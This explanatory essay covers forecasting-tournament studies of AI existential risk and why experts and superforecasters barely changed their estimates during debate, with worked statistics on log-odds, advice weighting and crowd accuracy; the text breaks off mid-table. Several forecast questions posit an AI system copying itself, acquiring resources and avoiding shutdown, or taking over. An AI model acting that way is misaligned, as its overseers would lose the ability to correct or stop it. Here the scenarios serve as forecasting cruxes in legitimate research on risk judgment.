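# When forecasters debate AI risk and barely change their minds: reasoning failure or protection against herding?

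## What happened when experts and forecasters debated AI risk, and why is it disputed?

Some researchers think advanced artificial intelligence has a substantial chance of wiping out humanity this century, while others who have looked at the same arguments put the chance at a fraction of one percent. Nobody can score these forecasts until 2100, and there are no past cases to count. In the meantime, researchers can ask people who have thought hard about the question for their probabilities, have them debate one another, and see whether their estimates change.

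The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how to improve predictions based on human judgment, ran two exercises in which AI experts and skilled forecasters debated AI risk, in 2022 and 2023. Both debates lasted weeks or months, and the participants barely changed their forecasts. This is called belief stasis, meaning little or no change in forecasts after people have exchanged arguments and seen each other's numbers. Convergence means that panel members' forecasts move closer together, whether or not they become more accurate.

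### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) ran from June through October 2022. Its 169 participants forecast and debated threats to humanity from AI, nuclear weapons, pathogens and other causes. They were either experts on one of these threats or superforecasters, generalists who had been among the most accurate in short-range forecasting tournaments, where most questions resolve within about two years. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with FRI, counts 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, but her table of AI forecasts lists 88 superforecasters, so the two figures may be reversed.

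Participants went through four stages, working alone at first and in teams later. The forecasts they recorded alone, before seeing anyone else's, are called first-round forecasts. Each team then wrote a rationale setting out its members' main arguments. The recruitment notice, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, offered $2,000 to $10,000 depending on engagement and accuracy, and there were prizes for good rationales.

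Paying forecasters for accuracy is hard when a question won't resolve until 2100. For questions that resolve after 2030, the organisers used reciprocal scoring, in which each forecaster also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say, and those who came closest scored highest. This gave participants a financial incentive to understand the other camp and to persuade it.

Participants estimated the probability that, by 2100, AI would either end the human species or reduce it to fewer than 5,000 people. The median superforecaster said 0.38% and the median AI expert 3%. For a milder catastrophe, in which AI kills more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, the medians were 2.13% and 12%. The two groups were further apart on AI, in percentage points, than on any other risk in the tournament.

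The organisers reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* that few of the experts and forecasters changed their minds, even among the most active participants and despite the money on offer for persuading others. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, the peer-reviewed account by Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), likewise reports that after four months of discussion, neither side had materially changed the other's views.

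The participants may not have really engaged with the debate, and several said something close to this in the comments under the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement. One doubted that written comment threads were adequate and had kept wishing for calls. Another had waited more than a week for feedback from a team of about a dozen mostly anonymous usernames, and had forgotten the details by the time it came. A third commenter pointed to the dropout rates, which were 51% for experts and 19% for superforecasters. If poor engagement explains why forecasts barely changed, the result reflects a tiring online tournament and has little to do with how people reason about AI. FRI designed its second project partly to test this explanation.

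### The 2023 adversarial collaboration

An adversarial collaboration is a joint project in which people who disagree try to locate and test the source of their disagreement. The one on AI risk ran through April and May 2023, with far fewer people than the XPT and far more contact between them. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe how they chose participants in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. Eleven "skeptics", nine of them superforecasters, had put the chance of AI extinction below 1% in the XPT and had written good rationales. Eleven "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the field, and the organisers expected each of them to give a figure above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, suggested many of the concerned participants. The organisers picked people for the size of their disagreement and their willingness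 to talk, so the participants are not a representative sample of any wider group.

Over eight weeks, the median skeptic worked 80 hours and the median concerned participant worked 31. The skeptics read a set of texts making the case for AI risk and could question outside specialists in three one-hour sessions. Every two weeks, each participant had a one-on-one video call with someone from the other camp, in which the two tried to summarise each other's views. Moderators sat in on about 35 of these calls.

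Much of the effort went into finding cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change a person's view on the larger dispute. The participants wanted cruxes that would resolve by 2030. Organisers and participants came up with roughly 250 ideas, made ten-minute forecasts on 33 of them, and spent about an hour each on the best four. One of the strongest asked whether an independent evaluator would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Learning the answer would, in expectation, shrink the gap between a typical skeptic and a typical concerned participant by about 5%, from 22.7 to about 21.5 percentage points.

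The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This is slightly broader than the XPT's question, since it covers both extinction and a collapse lasting at least a million years. The skeptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20%.

Much of even this small movement was a response to the news. GPT-4 had come out shortly before the project began, and governments and the public were starting to react. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them. Three of the six cited the policy response, including one who went from 60% to 30%. Another cited a better understanding of how often other species died out after humans arrived, the only reason given that looks like an argument about AI risk itself. Of the remaining two, one had moved some probability from existential catastrophe to a non-catastrophic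 AI takeover, and one gave no reason.

Lack of understanding does not seem to explain the result. In a closing survey, each side listed the other's best arguments, and the lists largely matched what the other side had written for itself. Rosenberg and colleagues call this moderate evidence against the idea that poor engagement kept views from changing, but say there may be a deeper kind of understanding that takes longer. Ezra Karger, FRI's research director, was firmer in an interview with Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. He said he saw no evidence that 1,000 hours would have brought agreement when 50 to 100 had not.

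The two camps agreed more on some questions than they did in their headline forecasts. Both thought AI would very probably outperform humans at more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive work by 2100 (medians of 90% for the skeptics and 88% for the concerned). Their median probabilities for a wider set of bad outcomes from AI over the next thousand years were 30% and 40%, respectively. A large part of the dispute is about timing. The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median skeptic expected this by 2450.

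*Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, a peer-reviewed paper published in *Risk Analysis* in December 2025, covers two studies. Small shifts also occur in debates on other topics. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars who had taken part in adversarial collaborations on subjects other than AI. About 34% reported that someone's beliefs had changed, 24% reported no change, and 41% gave answers that the researchers classed as complicated.

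### How small is "barely moved"?

How much the two sides converged depends on the scale. In percentage points, the gap between their 2023 medians shrank by about a fifth, from 24.9 to 19.9. Nearly all of that came from the concerned side, whose median fell from 25% to 20%, while the skeptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%.

Percentage points are a poor guide to how much a person has changed their mind when one of the numbers is tiny. Statisticians often use log-odds instead. If an event has probability *p*, its odds are *p*/(1 − *p*), and its log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds:

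log-odds = ln( *p* / (1 − *p*) )

A probability of 50% has log-odds of 0, 25% has about −1.10 and 0.1% has about −6.91. This scale is useful because it fits Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given evidence. Under the rule, evidence multiplies a person's odds by a factor that reflects how strongly it favours one answer over the other. Two people who agree on that factor therefore move the same distance in log-odds, however far apart they started.

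Measured this way, the concerned median moved by 0.29 and the skeptics' median by 0.18, and the gap between them shrank about 8%, from 5.81 to 5.34. The concerned median moved as if the group had seen evidence 1.33 times as likely in a world without a catastrophe as in a world with one. The skeptics' median moved as if they had seen evidence 1.2 times as likely in a world with a catastrophe as in a world without one. Closing the original gap would have taken evidence with a factor of 333.

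The choice between medians and means matters as well. The table works out the gap from the group figures that Rosenberg and colleagues published.

| Gap between the camps | Start | End | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medians, percentage points | 24.9 | 19.9 | −20% |
| Medians, log-odds | 5.81 | 5.34 | −8% |
| Means, percentage points | 27.9 | 23.3 | −16% |
| Means, log-odds | 4.29 | 4.21 | −2% |

The figure in the last row is so small because the skeptics' mean fell from 0.54% to 0.46%, even though their median rose. Measured by the mean, they moved slightly away from the people they were talking to.

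Whether to measure changes in percentage points or log-odds depends on the question. A government deciding how much to spend on preventing a catastrophe cares about expected harm, which is proportional to the probability, so the five-point change matters to it and the 0.02-point change does not. Log-odds seem better for measuring whether people responded to each other's arguments, and on that scale the description "barely moved" is accurate.

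As groups, the forecasters barely changed their minds. Most individuals did change their estimates, but only slightly and not all in the same direction. Panel members who keep their estimate after feedback are called holdouts, and those who move toward the group are called swingers. Half of the 22 participants moved toward the other camp, as six concerned members lowered their estimates and five skeptics raised theirs. Four other skeptics lowered their estimates, moving further from the concerned camp. The remaining seven were holdouts, including one skeptic whose only change was to correct a typing error.

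### Accuracy and spread

People arguing about whether this outcome was good or bad tend to conflate three quantities: the accuracy of each member's forecasts, the accuracy of the aggregate forecast (a single number computed from the panel's forecasts, such as the mean or median), and how much members' forecasts differ from one another.

Suppose a jar holds 100 marbles and two people guess 80 and 120. Each is off by 20, but their average is exactly right. After talking, they both settle on 110. Each guess is now more accurate, but the average is worse. They could instead have both settled on 100, which would have kept the average right. The two guesses converge in either case, so knowing whether the spread narrowed is not enough to tell whether talking made the average worse.

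Of the three, only the spread can be observed today for the forecasts about 2100. The closest available evidence on the other two comes from short-range XPT questions whose answers are now known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that on 38 of those questions, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and the median of everyone's forecasts was clearly more accurate than the typical individual's.

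The aggregate forecast in the 2023 project also depends heavily on whether one uses the median or the mean. The highest initial forecast among the skeptics was 3% and the lowest among the concerned participants was 4%, so the median of all 22 forecasts started halfway between them, at 3.5%. It ended at 2.2%, while the mean fell from about 14.5% to 12.1%. This choice affects the aggregate much more than eight weeks of debate did.

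### The two readings

One reading is that participants barely changed their minds because they reasoned badly. Two groups whose odds differ by a factor of several hundred cannot both be near the right answer. Each knew that the other included capable people who had spent dozens of hours on the question and could restate the opposing side's best arguments. Continued disagreement from such people is evidence, and anyone who gave it real weight should have moved noticeably. Those who did not must have thought their own judgment far better than everyone else's, or looked mainly for support for what they already believed. Karger and colleagues lean toward an explanation like the second. On this reading, a panel that reasoned well would have finished much closer together, and the remaining gap is a reason to trust its members less.

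On the other reading, forecasters who hear the other side out and keep their own numbers are protecting the panel's combined forecast. Combining forecasts works best when members' errors are independent, because uncorrelated errors tend to cancel out. Discussion can destroy that independence through conformity, which is moving toward a view because others hold it rather than because of the evidence for it. The result is herding, in which members copy one another until the panel provides less information than its size suggests. Organisers have long tried to prevent this with the Delphi method, in which people give repeated anonymous estimates and get feedback on the group's answers between rounds, but defenders of this reading suspect that much of the agreement in such panels is still conformity. They can also cite the 2023 project's finding that, for both camps, one of the most informative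 cruxes was whether their own peers would change their minds about AI risk by 2030. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants would be more likely to take such a change as a sign of new information than to simply defer to their friends, but they could not separate the two explanations.

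## When is refusing to move a reasoning failure?

Much of the case that refusing to move reflects bias comes from experiments on simpler questions than AI risk. In these experiments, people who learn that someone else reached a different answer usually move toward it less than they should.

### How much weight people give to advice

In a typical experiment, a participant answers a question, sees another person's answer and then gives a final one. The weight on advice is the share of the distance to the other person's answer that the participant covers:

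weight on advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

Suppose someone guesses that the Suez Canal opened in 1850, hears a guess of 1900 and settles on 1865. They have moved 15 of the 50 years toward the other guess, so they gave the advice a weight of 30%. Ignoring it would be a weight of 0%, and splitting the difference would be 50%.

*Advice Taking in Decision Making* (Yaniv and Kleinberger, 2000) found in experiments that participants gave their own first answers much more weight than the advice they received. Psychologists call this egocentric discounting, and the average weight on advice in such studies is often around 30%. *Receiving Other People's Advice* (Yaniv, 2004) found that advice made people more accurate, though less so than it could have. More knowledgeable participants discounted advice more heavily, and participants generally discounted it more the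 further it was from their own first answer.

If two people's errors are independent and equally large on average, the best weight for each to put on the other's estimate is 50%. With a weight of *w*, the expected squared error is [(1 − *w*)² + *w*²] times what it would be if the person ignored the advice. This is 0.5 for someone who splits the difference and 0.58 for someone who always uses a weight of 30%, so a steady 30% loses little accuracy. But Jack Soll and Richard Larrick looked at individual answers in *Strategies for Revising Judgment* (2009) and found that people often just picked one of the two estimates, usually their own. Someone who ignores the advice on 40% of questions and splits the difference on the rest also has an average weight of 30%, but an expected squared error of 0.7. Most of Soll and Larrick's participants would have been more accurate if they had averaged every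 time.

The same calculation gives a rough measure for the 2023 adversarial collaboration between skeptics and people concerned about AI, if each camp's median is treated as one person's forecast and the other camp's starting median as the advice. In log-odds, the concerned camp gave the skeptics' view a weight of about 5%, and the skeptics gave the concerned view about 3%. If errors are independent, the best weight on advice is *s*² / (*s*² + *a*²), where *s* is the size of one's own typical error and *a* is the adviser's. Weights of 3% to 5% are right only if the other camp's typical error is four to six times one's own, which cannot be true for both camps.

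The problem with this comparison is that laboratory participants give their first answer before any contact with the adviser, while the people in the 2023 project already knew that informed people disagreed with them. The skeptics had even taken part in the 2022 tournament. Participants may therefore have adjusted for the disagreement before the project recorded any forecasts. If so, the adjustment was small, since the two groups' median odds still differed by a factor of 333.

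### Long-range forecasts and missing feedback

Karger and colleagues argue that it would be puzzling for participants in the 2022 tournament to have changed their minds so little if they were carefully weighing clues about the distant future, as Bayes' rule requires. They would find it less puzzling if participants were looking for evidence that confirmed what they already thought, and felt freer to do so because no result would come in time to embarrass and correct them.

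Two findings support this. People who strongly believed in AI risk made particularly extreme forecasts on long-range questions but not on short-range ones. They also overestimated how high other people's long-range forecasts of AI risk would be. The first finding would be expected from people who restrain themselves only when they expect to be scored. The second fits people who mostly look at material that agrees with them and so overestimate how common their view is. The tournament rewarded participants for predicting one another's forecasts, so this mistake counted against them.

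The researchers had raised the feedback problem three months before the tournament began, when Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) described existential risk in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* as a subject with slow feedback on accuracy and few good short-term indicators.

Still, both findings have other explanations. Many people who worry about AI think the danger comes once AI is far more capable than humans. Someone who honestly holds that view will give ordinary forecasts for the next few years and alarming ones for 2100. The difference between the short-range and long-range forecasts follows from the view, so it isn't evidence about whether the person expects to be embarrassed.

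How much forecasters disagree about the near term also depends on which questions they are asked. The tournament asked when AI would first win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and the experts said 2030 while the superforecasters said 2035. *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* reports more agreement on near-term AI outcomes than on AI risk. But the 2023 project asked about dangerous behaviour as well as capabilities, and the camps were far apart even on questions that would resolve by 2030. Rosenberg and colleagues report that the median concerned participant gave a 25% chance that an evaluator would find AI able to copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown, while the median skeptic gave 1%. For two separate events in which AI kills large and growing numbers of people, the medians were 5% and 0.25%.

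These short-range forecasts are quite extreme, and they can be checked against what happens by 2030. That counts against the idea that concerned people make bold forecasts only when nobody can check them, but it doesn't rule it out, since 2030 was seven years away and the published results list participants under aliases.

The second finding has a similar weakness. The Forecasting Research Institute reported that participants who were best at predicting others' views gave lower estimates of risk, but this could have happened even if both camps were equally prone to assuming that others think as they do. A person who puts AI extinction at 20% and partly makes that assumption will guess too high when predicting a group whose median is 3% or less. A person at 0.3% can make the same assumption and still come close, because their own view happens to be near the group's.

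### Does this explain the superforecasters?

Superforecasters barely moved either, but the evidence in Karger and colleagues' abstract is about the experts. To apply the confirmation account to everyone, someone would have to show that superforecasters were also protecting a conclusion. They had the opportunity to do so, since they had no more feedback about 2100 than the experts had, but their motive is less clear.

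A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the 2023 project argued that AI safety researchers have a stronger motive to hold their position than superforecasters do. If the researchers are right, they are among the most important people in history, whereas a superforecaster loses little by going from 0.1% to 2%. In the forum thread *Tetlock on low AI xrisk*, a commenter answered a similar charge by saying that it could also be made against people who study nuclear war or climate change, and that it was unconvincing without further evidence. Experts in the tournament did give higher estimates than superforecasters for every extinction risk, as we would expect if the charge were true. But people who already think a risk is large are also more likely to choose to study it, which could produce the same pattern.

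The Forecasting Research Institute found that participants, especially superforecasters, underestimated AI progress on several benchmark questions that have since resolved. A lack of feedback doesn't easily explain the superforecasters' errors, because they knew these questions would resolve within a few years. A habit of expecting slow change would explain both these errors and their low estimates for 2100 better than a tendency to seek confirming evidence only when scoring is far off.

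A skeptic should also expect to move far only rarely, because a coherent forecaster's current probability equals the average of the probabilities they expect to hold later. As Rosenberg and colleagues point out, someone at 0.1% therefore cannot give more than a 10% chance to ending up above 1%, since a 10% chance of reaching 1% already contributes the full 0.1% to that average. Someone at 25% can coherently give up to a 76% chance of falling to 1% or below.

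This defence depends on the starting figure being reasonable, and the skeptics look most vulnerable on this point. If a skeptic thinks there is a 5% chance that the concerned camp has analysed the problem correctly and that 20% is the right figure, the skeptic's own forecast has to be at least 1% (5% of 20%). To finish at 0.12%, as the median skeptic did, they must put the chance that the other camp is right at no more than 0.6%. That is a lot of confidence to have after studying the other camp's arguments for 80 hours. By contrast, a concerned participant could finish at 20% while giving the skeptics an even chance of being right, provided their own analysis gave about 40%.

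### Whose change of mind would count?

Each side in the 2023 project was more interested in its own members' opinions than in the other side's. Rosenberg and colleagues ranked possible cruxes by value of information, which is how much a forecaster expects to learn from an answer, weighted by how likely each answer is. They expressed this as a share of what the forecaster would learn from knowing for certain whether AI causes an existential catastrophe.

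The skeptics' best question was whether, in 2030, the median superforecaster from the tournament would put the chance of extinction from AI at 5% or more. It was worth 1.15% of the maximum to the median skeptic, but only 0.43% to the concerned group. The concerned group's best question was whether, by 2030, at least three of five named alignment researchers, who work on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, would say their estimate of AI risk had halved. It was worth 2.43% to the median concerned participant and nothing to the median skeptic.

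If the alignment researchers halved their estimates, the concerned group's median would fall to 6%, about a quarter of its starting level, and if they did not, it would rise to about 32%. If the superforecasters reached 5%, the skeptics' median would rise from 0.1% to 1%. Eight weeks of the other side's arguments had barely moved either group, yet both expected to move substantially if their own colleagues changed their estimates.

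Rosenberg and colleagues conclude that both groups trust authorities similar to themselves much more than authorities similar to the other group. They may be right, but both questions describe one camp moving toward the other, so they differ in more than whose opinion changes. A skeptic at 0.1% has little reason to react if an alignment researcher drops from 30% to 15%, because the researcher's estimate is still far higher than theirs. A concerned participant at 25% has little reason to react if superforecasters rise to 5%. But if your own colleagues move toward the other camp, they have probably seen something that outweighed the reasons you share with them. A fairer test of trust would be to ask skeptics how they would respond if alignment researchers' estimates dropped below 0.1% or rose even further.

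The peer-update crux is therefore weaker evidence of bias than it first appears. It suggests that participants were open to changing their minds and were waiting for a signal from people whose methods they trusted.

### Tired participants and familiar arguments

Participants in the 2022 tournament have their own explanations. Damien Laird, whom Rosenberg and colleagues quote, saw his team post fewer comments and messages over the months. Another participant recalled that experts and superforecasters began their exchange only after months of work, when the rules no longer required anyone to post. The same person thought other causes mattered more, including biases on both sides, and wondered whether strong team identities had made everyone more stubborn. Peter McCluskey admitted he had mostly forgotten that smart people thought AI was overhyped, and was unprepared to argue with them.

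Fading effort may well have mattered in 2022, but it doesn't fit the more intensive 2023 project well. Team identity is harder to dismiss, because that project also sorted people into two named camps, and moderators stepped in a few times when exchanges turned combative. Still, relations were mostly decent. Seven of the 11 skeptics and six of the 11 concerned participants said they were satisfied with the other group, although three of the concerned were dissatisfied.

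Both camps could also summarise each other's arguments well, which is evidence against the view that they weren't listening. But each summary left out something important. The skeptics' summary omitted the concerned group's first argument, that many things would have to go right for humanity to survive. The concerned group's summary omitted the skeptics' claim that 2100 is too soon for AI to become dangerous enough to cause extinction. These omissions matter because skeptics tend to see extinction as the end of a long chain of unlikely steps, while the concerned group sees survival that way, and because much of their dispute is about timing.

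Another reply to the charge of bias is that participants had heard most of the arguments before, and an argument can only move someone once. AI safety researchers had met the usual objections many times, and the skeptics had already spent months on the subject in the tournament. If this explains the lack of movement, people new to the subject should move much more.

Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed the audience at a public event at Harvard in March 2026. Soares gave a 13-minute talk on the case that advanced AI could kill everyone, Kestin put counterarguments to him in a 35-minute conversation, and then the audience asked questions. Before and after the event, people estimated the chance that AI would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment if companies carried on largely unimpeded. They chose one of seven ranges, and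 89 people answered both times.

| Familiarity with the arguments before the event | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The remaining person had heard nothing about the subject before. The groups began with similar estimates, so a lower starting point doesn't explain why the newcomers moved more. The result for self-described experts depends on two people who changed their answers.

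This supports the familiarity explanation, but bias would produce much the same table. Yaniv's better-informed participants also discounted advice more. That makes sense for people who make smaller errors, but people who overrate their judgment would do the same. The Harvard study also doesn't show that the newcomers reasoned well. They had just heard a well-known advocate make his case, and Kestin and Soares acknowledge that this may have created social pressure to report higher numbers. The newcomers' confidence also rose the most, by 0.8 on a five-point scale, after about an hour on a question that specialists have argued over for years. Kestin and Soares take the link between changed estimates and higher confidence as a sign of genuine updating, but a persuasive talk based on weak evidence could have the same effect.

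A debate can give people a good reason to become more confident in what they already thought. According to *Deliberation and confidence change*, this may be rational for someone who expects objections to their view and doesn't hear any. Suppose someone is 70% sure of a claim, and thinks a serious objection would come up half the time if the claim is false but only a tenth of the time if it is true. If none comes up, they should be about 81% sure by Bayes' rule. Something like this may have happened to the four skeptics who lowered their estimates during the 2023 project. It could also happen to both camps at once, in which case an honest debate would push them further apart.

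### Does a peer's disagreement require movement?

So far the argument has assumed that the other side's disagreement is itself a reason to move, even when its arguments are familiar. Philosophers dispute this. Conciliationists hold that you should become less confident when you learn that a peer disagrees, where a peer is someone as well informed as you and as good at judging the evidence. In *Epistemology of Disagreement* (2007), David Christensen gives the example of two friends who split a restaurant bill in their heads and get different answers, $43 each and $45 each. They have equally good records at this kind of sum, so each should take seriously the possibility that the mistake is their own. In *Reflection and Disagreement* (2007), Adam Elga defends a precise version of conciliationism, often called the equal weight view, which holds that you should be no more confident that you are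 the one who got it right than you would have been before working through the question.

Thomas Kelly took the opposite view, known as steadfastness, in *The Epistemic Significance of Disagreement* (2005). On this view, what someone should believe depends on what the evidence supports, so a peer's disagreement alone doesn't oblige them to move. If one friend has done the sum correctly and the other hasn't, the first has good reason to say $43 despite the other's mistake.

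On Kelly's view, a person is justified in refusing to move only if they have weighed the evidence correctly. At most one of the two camps on the AI risk panels can have done that, and an outsider cannot tell which, so the view supports the panels less than it might seem to.

Conciliationism requires deciding who counts as a peer, which is difficult here. Elga discusses people who disagree about abortion and about many connected moral and factual questions. Each may reasonably think the other is usually wrong about such questions, and so not a peer on abortion. The AI camps are in a similar position. According to Rosenberg and colleagues, the skeptics started from the idea that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from cases in which a more intelligent species wiped out others. The concerned group was also more willing to trust theoretical arguments with many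 steps.

But this defense is too easy, because anyone can treat an opponent as less reliable by pointing to everything else they disagree about. Christensen proposes judging the other person's reliability without relying on the reasoning in dispute. The 2022 tournament provides one such independent measure, the short-range questions, on which experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. That result makes it hard for either group to claim that the other is generally incompetent, but it is much weaker evidence about who is better at forecasting 2100.

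*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* describes Robert Aumann's proof that rational people must agree if they start with the same probabilities and have common knowledge of each other's rationality and current probabilities. The AI camps started with different probabilities. People who agree about the strength of new evidence move equally far in log-odds, so the gap between the camps could persist even if both updated flawlessly. It is harder to say whether either camp had good grounds for its starting probabilities.

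### Telling bias from justified persistence

Researchers can't tell whether refusing to move is a reasoning failure from how far people moved or from the reasons they give. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, scholars who hadn't changed their beliefs cited strong evidence for their original hypothesis, as both careful and stubborn people would. Bowes (2025), in *An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity*, a study of political beliefs, more helpfully defines rigidity as updating less in response to evidence. To apply this definition to AI risk, researchers need to know how strong the evidence was for the person who received it.

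One way to identify a reasoning failure is to ask participants before the debate which of the other side's arguments they already know and how strong they expect its case to be. Someone who then hears only familiar arguments has no reason to move, but someone who calls an argument both new and strong would need to explain why their forecast stayed the same. *Why They Disagree*, an INSEAD working paper, sorts the claims in AI risk debates into definitions, facts, causes and moral premises. Researchers could use these categories to check whether someone who gives up a factual or causal premise also changes the forecast that was based on it.

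Organisers could also test whether people judge an argument by who makes it. They would show everyone the same anonymous argument, telling half that it came from their own camp and half that it came from the other. The two groups might reasonably judge it somewhat differently if it depends on facts they must take on trust. If it consists of steps they can check themselves, a large difference would suggest bias.

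Repeated forecasts can also be used to test whether someone underreacts to evidence. Forecasters who take full account of what they know should not be able to predict which way they will revise next, because they would already have made the change. A long run of small revisions in one direction therefore suggests that a forecaster gives new evidence too little weight. All six concerned participants who changed their forecasts in 2023 lowered them. If rises and falls were equally likely and independent, the chance of all six changes going the same way would be 1 in 32. But three of the six were reacting to the same political news, and one round of revisions is too little evidence to judge by.

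The 2023 participants have already set up what may be the best test, by recording what they would believe if particular events happened by 2030. The median skeptic said their estimate would rise from 0.1% to 1% if AI were found to be able to copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. If that happens and skeptics stay at 0.1%, they will have failed to update as they said they would. If there is no such finding by 2030, the concerned group should, by its own account, become slightly less worried. But Rosenberg and colleagues note that people may picture different events when they read the same question. Someone who expects dangerous AI imagines a system resisting a powerful government, while a skeptic imagines something harmless that meets the criteria on a technicality. Skeptics could then decline to update and say, perhaps sincerely, that this wasn't the event they had in mind. To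 prevent this, participants would have to agree beforehand which versions of the event would count and how far each should move their estimates.

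## How can a panel gain or lose accuracy when its members agree?

People who consult a panel usually want a single combined forecast, which can be accurate even when the members' individual forecasts are not. Defenders of belief stasis can therefore accept that each member would have become more accurate by moving toward the others, and still argue that the combined forecast was better because nobody did. *When Is a Crowd Wise?* (2014) describes how seeing each other's predictions makes people's predictions more correlated and can make the crowd less accurate. The mathematics behind this argument supports a narrower claim than its defenders need.

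### The diversity prediction theorem

Suppose the true answer to a question is θ, and the members of a panel give estimates *x*ᵢ with a mean of *x̄*. Then:

(*x̄* − θ)² = average of (*x*ᵢ − θ)² − average of (*x*ᵢ − *x̄*)²

The squared error of a panel's mean estimate equals the average squared error of its members' estimates minus the variance of those estimates. Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011), in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, credit this "diversity prediction theorem" to a 2007 book by Scott Page and an earlier paper on neural networks.

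The proof splits each person's error into two parts, their distance from the mean and the mean's distance from the truth:

*x*ᵢ − θ = (*x*ᵢ − *x̄*) + (*x̄* − θ)

Squaring the right-hand side gives the square of each part plus a cross term, 2(*x*ᵢ − *x̄*)(*x̄* − θ). The cross term averages to zero over the panel because deviations from a mean sum to zero. The average individual squared error is therefore the variance plus the squared error of the mean, and rearranging gives the theorem.

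If the true answer is 10 and three people estimate 4, 8 and 15, their mean is 9, which is closer to the truth than any of their estimates. The individual squared errors are 36, 4 and 25, which average 21.67. The squared distances from the mean are 25, 1 and 36, which average 20.67. Subtracting the second average from the first gives 1, the squared error of the mean.

The theorem holds for any set of numbers, however badly people reasoned in producing them. Becker, Guilbeault and Smith (2021) point out in *The Crowd Classification Problem* that less variance means more error for the group only if the average individual error stays the same. That average often changes when people learn each other's estimates, so keeping the variance high does not necessarily keep the panel's error low.

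### What convergence does to the mean

Suppose the three people see each other's estimates and each moves halfway to the mean. Their estimates are now 6.5, 8.5 and 12. The mean is still 9, so it is as accurate as before, but the variance has fallen by three quarters and the average individual squared error has fallen from 21.67 to 6.17.

Suppose the person who said 15 is the loudest, and the other two move halfway to 15 instead. They end up at 9.5 and 11.5, the mean rises to 12, and its squared error rises from 1 to 4. The table shows three other ways the panel could converge.

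| Who moves | New estimates | Average individual squared error | Variance | Squared error of the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 4, 8, 15 | 21.67 | 20.67 | 1 |
| Everyone, halfway to the mean | 6.5, 8.5, 12 | 6.17 | 5.17 | 1 |
| Everyone, halfway to 15 | 9.5, 11.5, 15 | 9.17 | 5.17 | 4 |
| Everyone, halfway to 8 | 6, 8, 11.5 | 7.42 | 5.17 | 2.25 |
| Only the person at 4, halfway to the mean | 6.5, 8, 15 | 13.75 | 13.72 | 0.03 |
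| Only the person at 15, halfway to the mean | 4, 8, 12 | 14.67 | 10.67 | 4 |

If everyone moves halfway to the same target, the variance falls to 5.17 wherever the target is, but the error of the mean depends on the target. More generally, if everyone covers a share *w* of the distance to a target, the variance is multiplied by (1 − *w*)², and the mean covers the same share of its own distance to the target. Narrowing the spread therefore doesn't in itself make the mean less accurate. In this example, moving halfway brings the mean closer to the truth if the target is between 9 and 13.

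The case of the loud member is the best argument for the safeguard view. Nobody's estimate got worse and two people's improved, yet the panel's mean got worse because the low estimates no longer offset the high one. Even following the most accurate member would have made the mean worse, because that person's estimate of 8 and the mean were both too low.

But the same arithmetic shows that keeping an estimate unchanged has no special value. The mean becomes almost perfect when only the person at 4 moves, but its error quadruples when only the person at 15 does. A panel benefits from having some members move and others stay put if the errors of those who move were pulling the mean off course.

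In the 2023 adversarial collaboration, the mean of all 22 forecasts fell from about 14.5% to 12.1%, almost entirely because concerned participants lowered theirs. This made the mean more accurate if the probability best supported by the evidence is below about 13.3%, the midpoint of the two figures, and less accurate if it is higher. The median depended only on the forecasts of the highest skeptic and the lowest concerned participant, so the other 20 members could have moved anywhere on their own side of those two without changing it.

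Discussion can also make a panel's average estimate more accurate while leading more of its members to vote for the wrong decision. Becker and colleagues imagine a committee deciding whether to build software or buy it for $100,000, when building it would actually cost less. Before discussion, the mean estimate of the building cost is $132,500, and 60% of members would vote against building. Afterwards, the mean is $120,000, which is closer to the truth, but 80% would vote against building because some members' estimates have risen above $100,000. The same could happen to an AI risk panel if a government asked only how many members put the risk above 1%.

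### How many forecasters is a panel worth?

The theorem describes estimates that people have already given. Independence matters for predicting how large the mean's error is likely to be. Suppose *n* forecasters have no tendency to guess too high or too low, each one's error has variance *σ*², and the errors of any two have correlation *r*, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. The sum of their errors then has a variance made up of *n* terms of *σ*² and *n*(*n* − 1) terms of *rσ*². Dividing by *n*² gives the variance of the mean's error:

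*σ*² × [1 + (*n* − 1)*r*] / *n*

A panel of *m* forecasters with independent errors would have a variance of *σ*²/*m*. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of forecasters:

*m* = *n* / [1 + (*n* − 1)*r*]

Clemen and Winkler (1985) report this result in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* and describe the upper bounds on what dependent sources can provide as "remarkably low". As a panel grows, its effective number approaches 1/*r* but never exceeds it. The table shows this for panels the size of the 2023 project and the 2022 tournament.

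| Correlation between errors | 22 forecasters | 169 forecasters | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22 | 169 | None |
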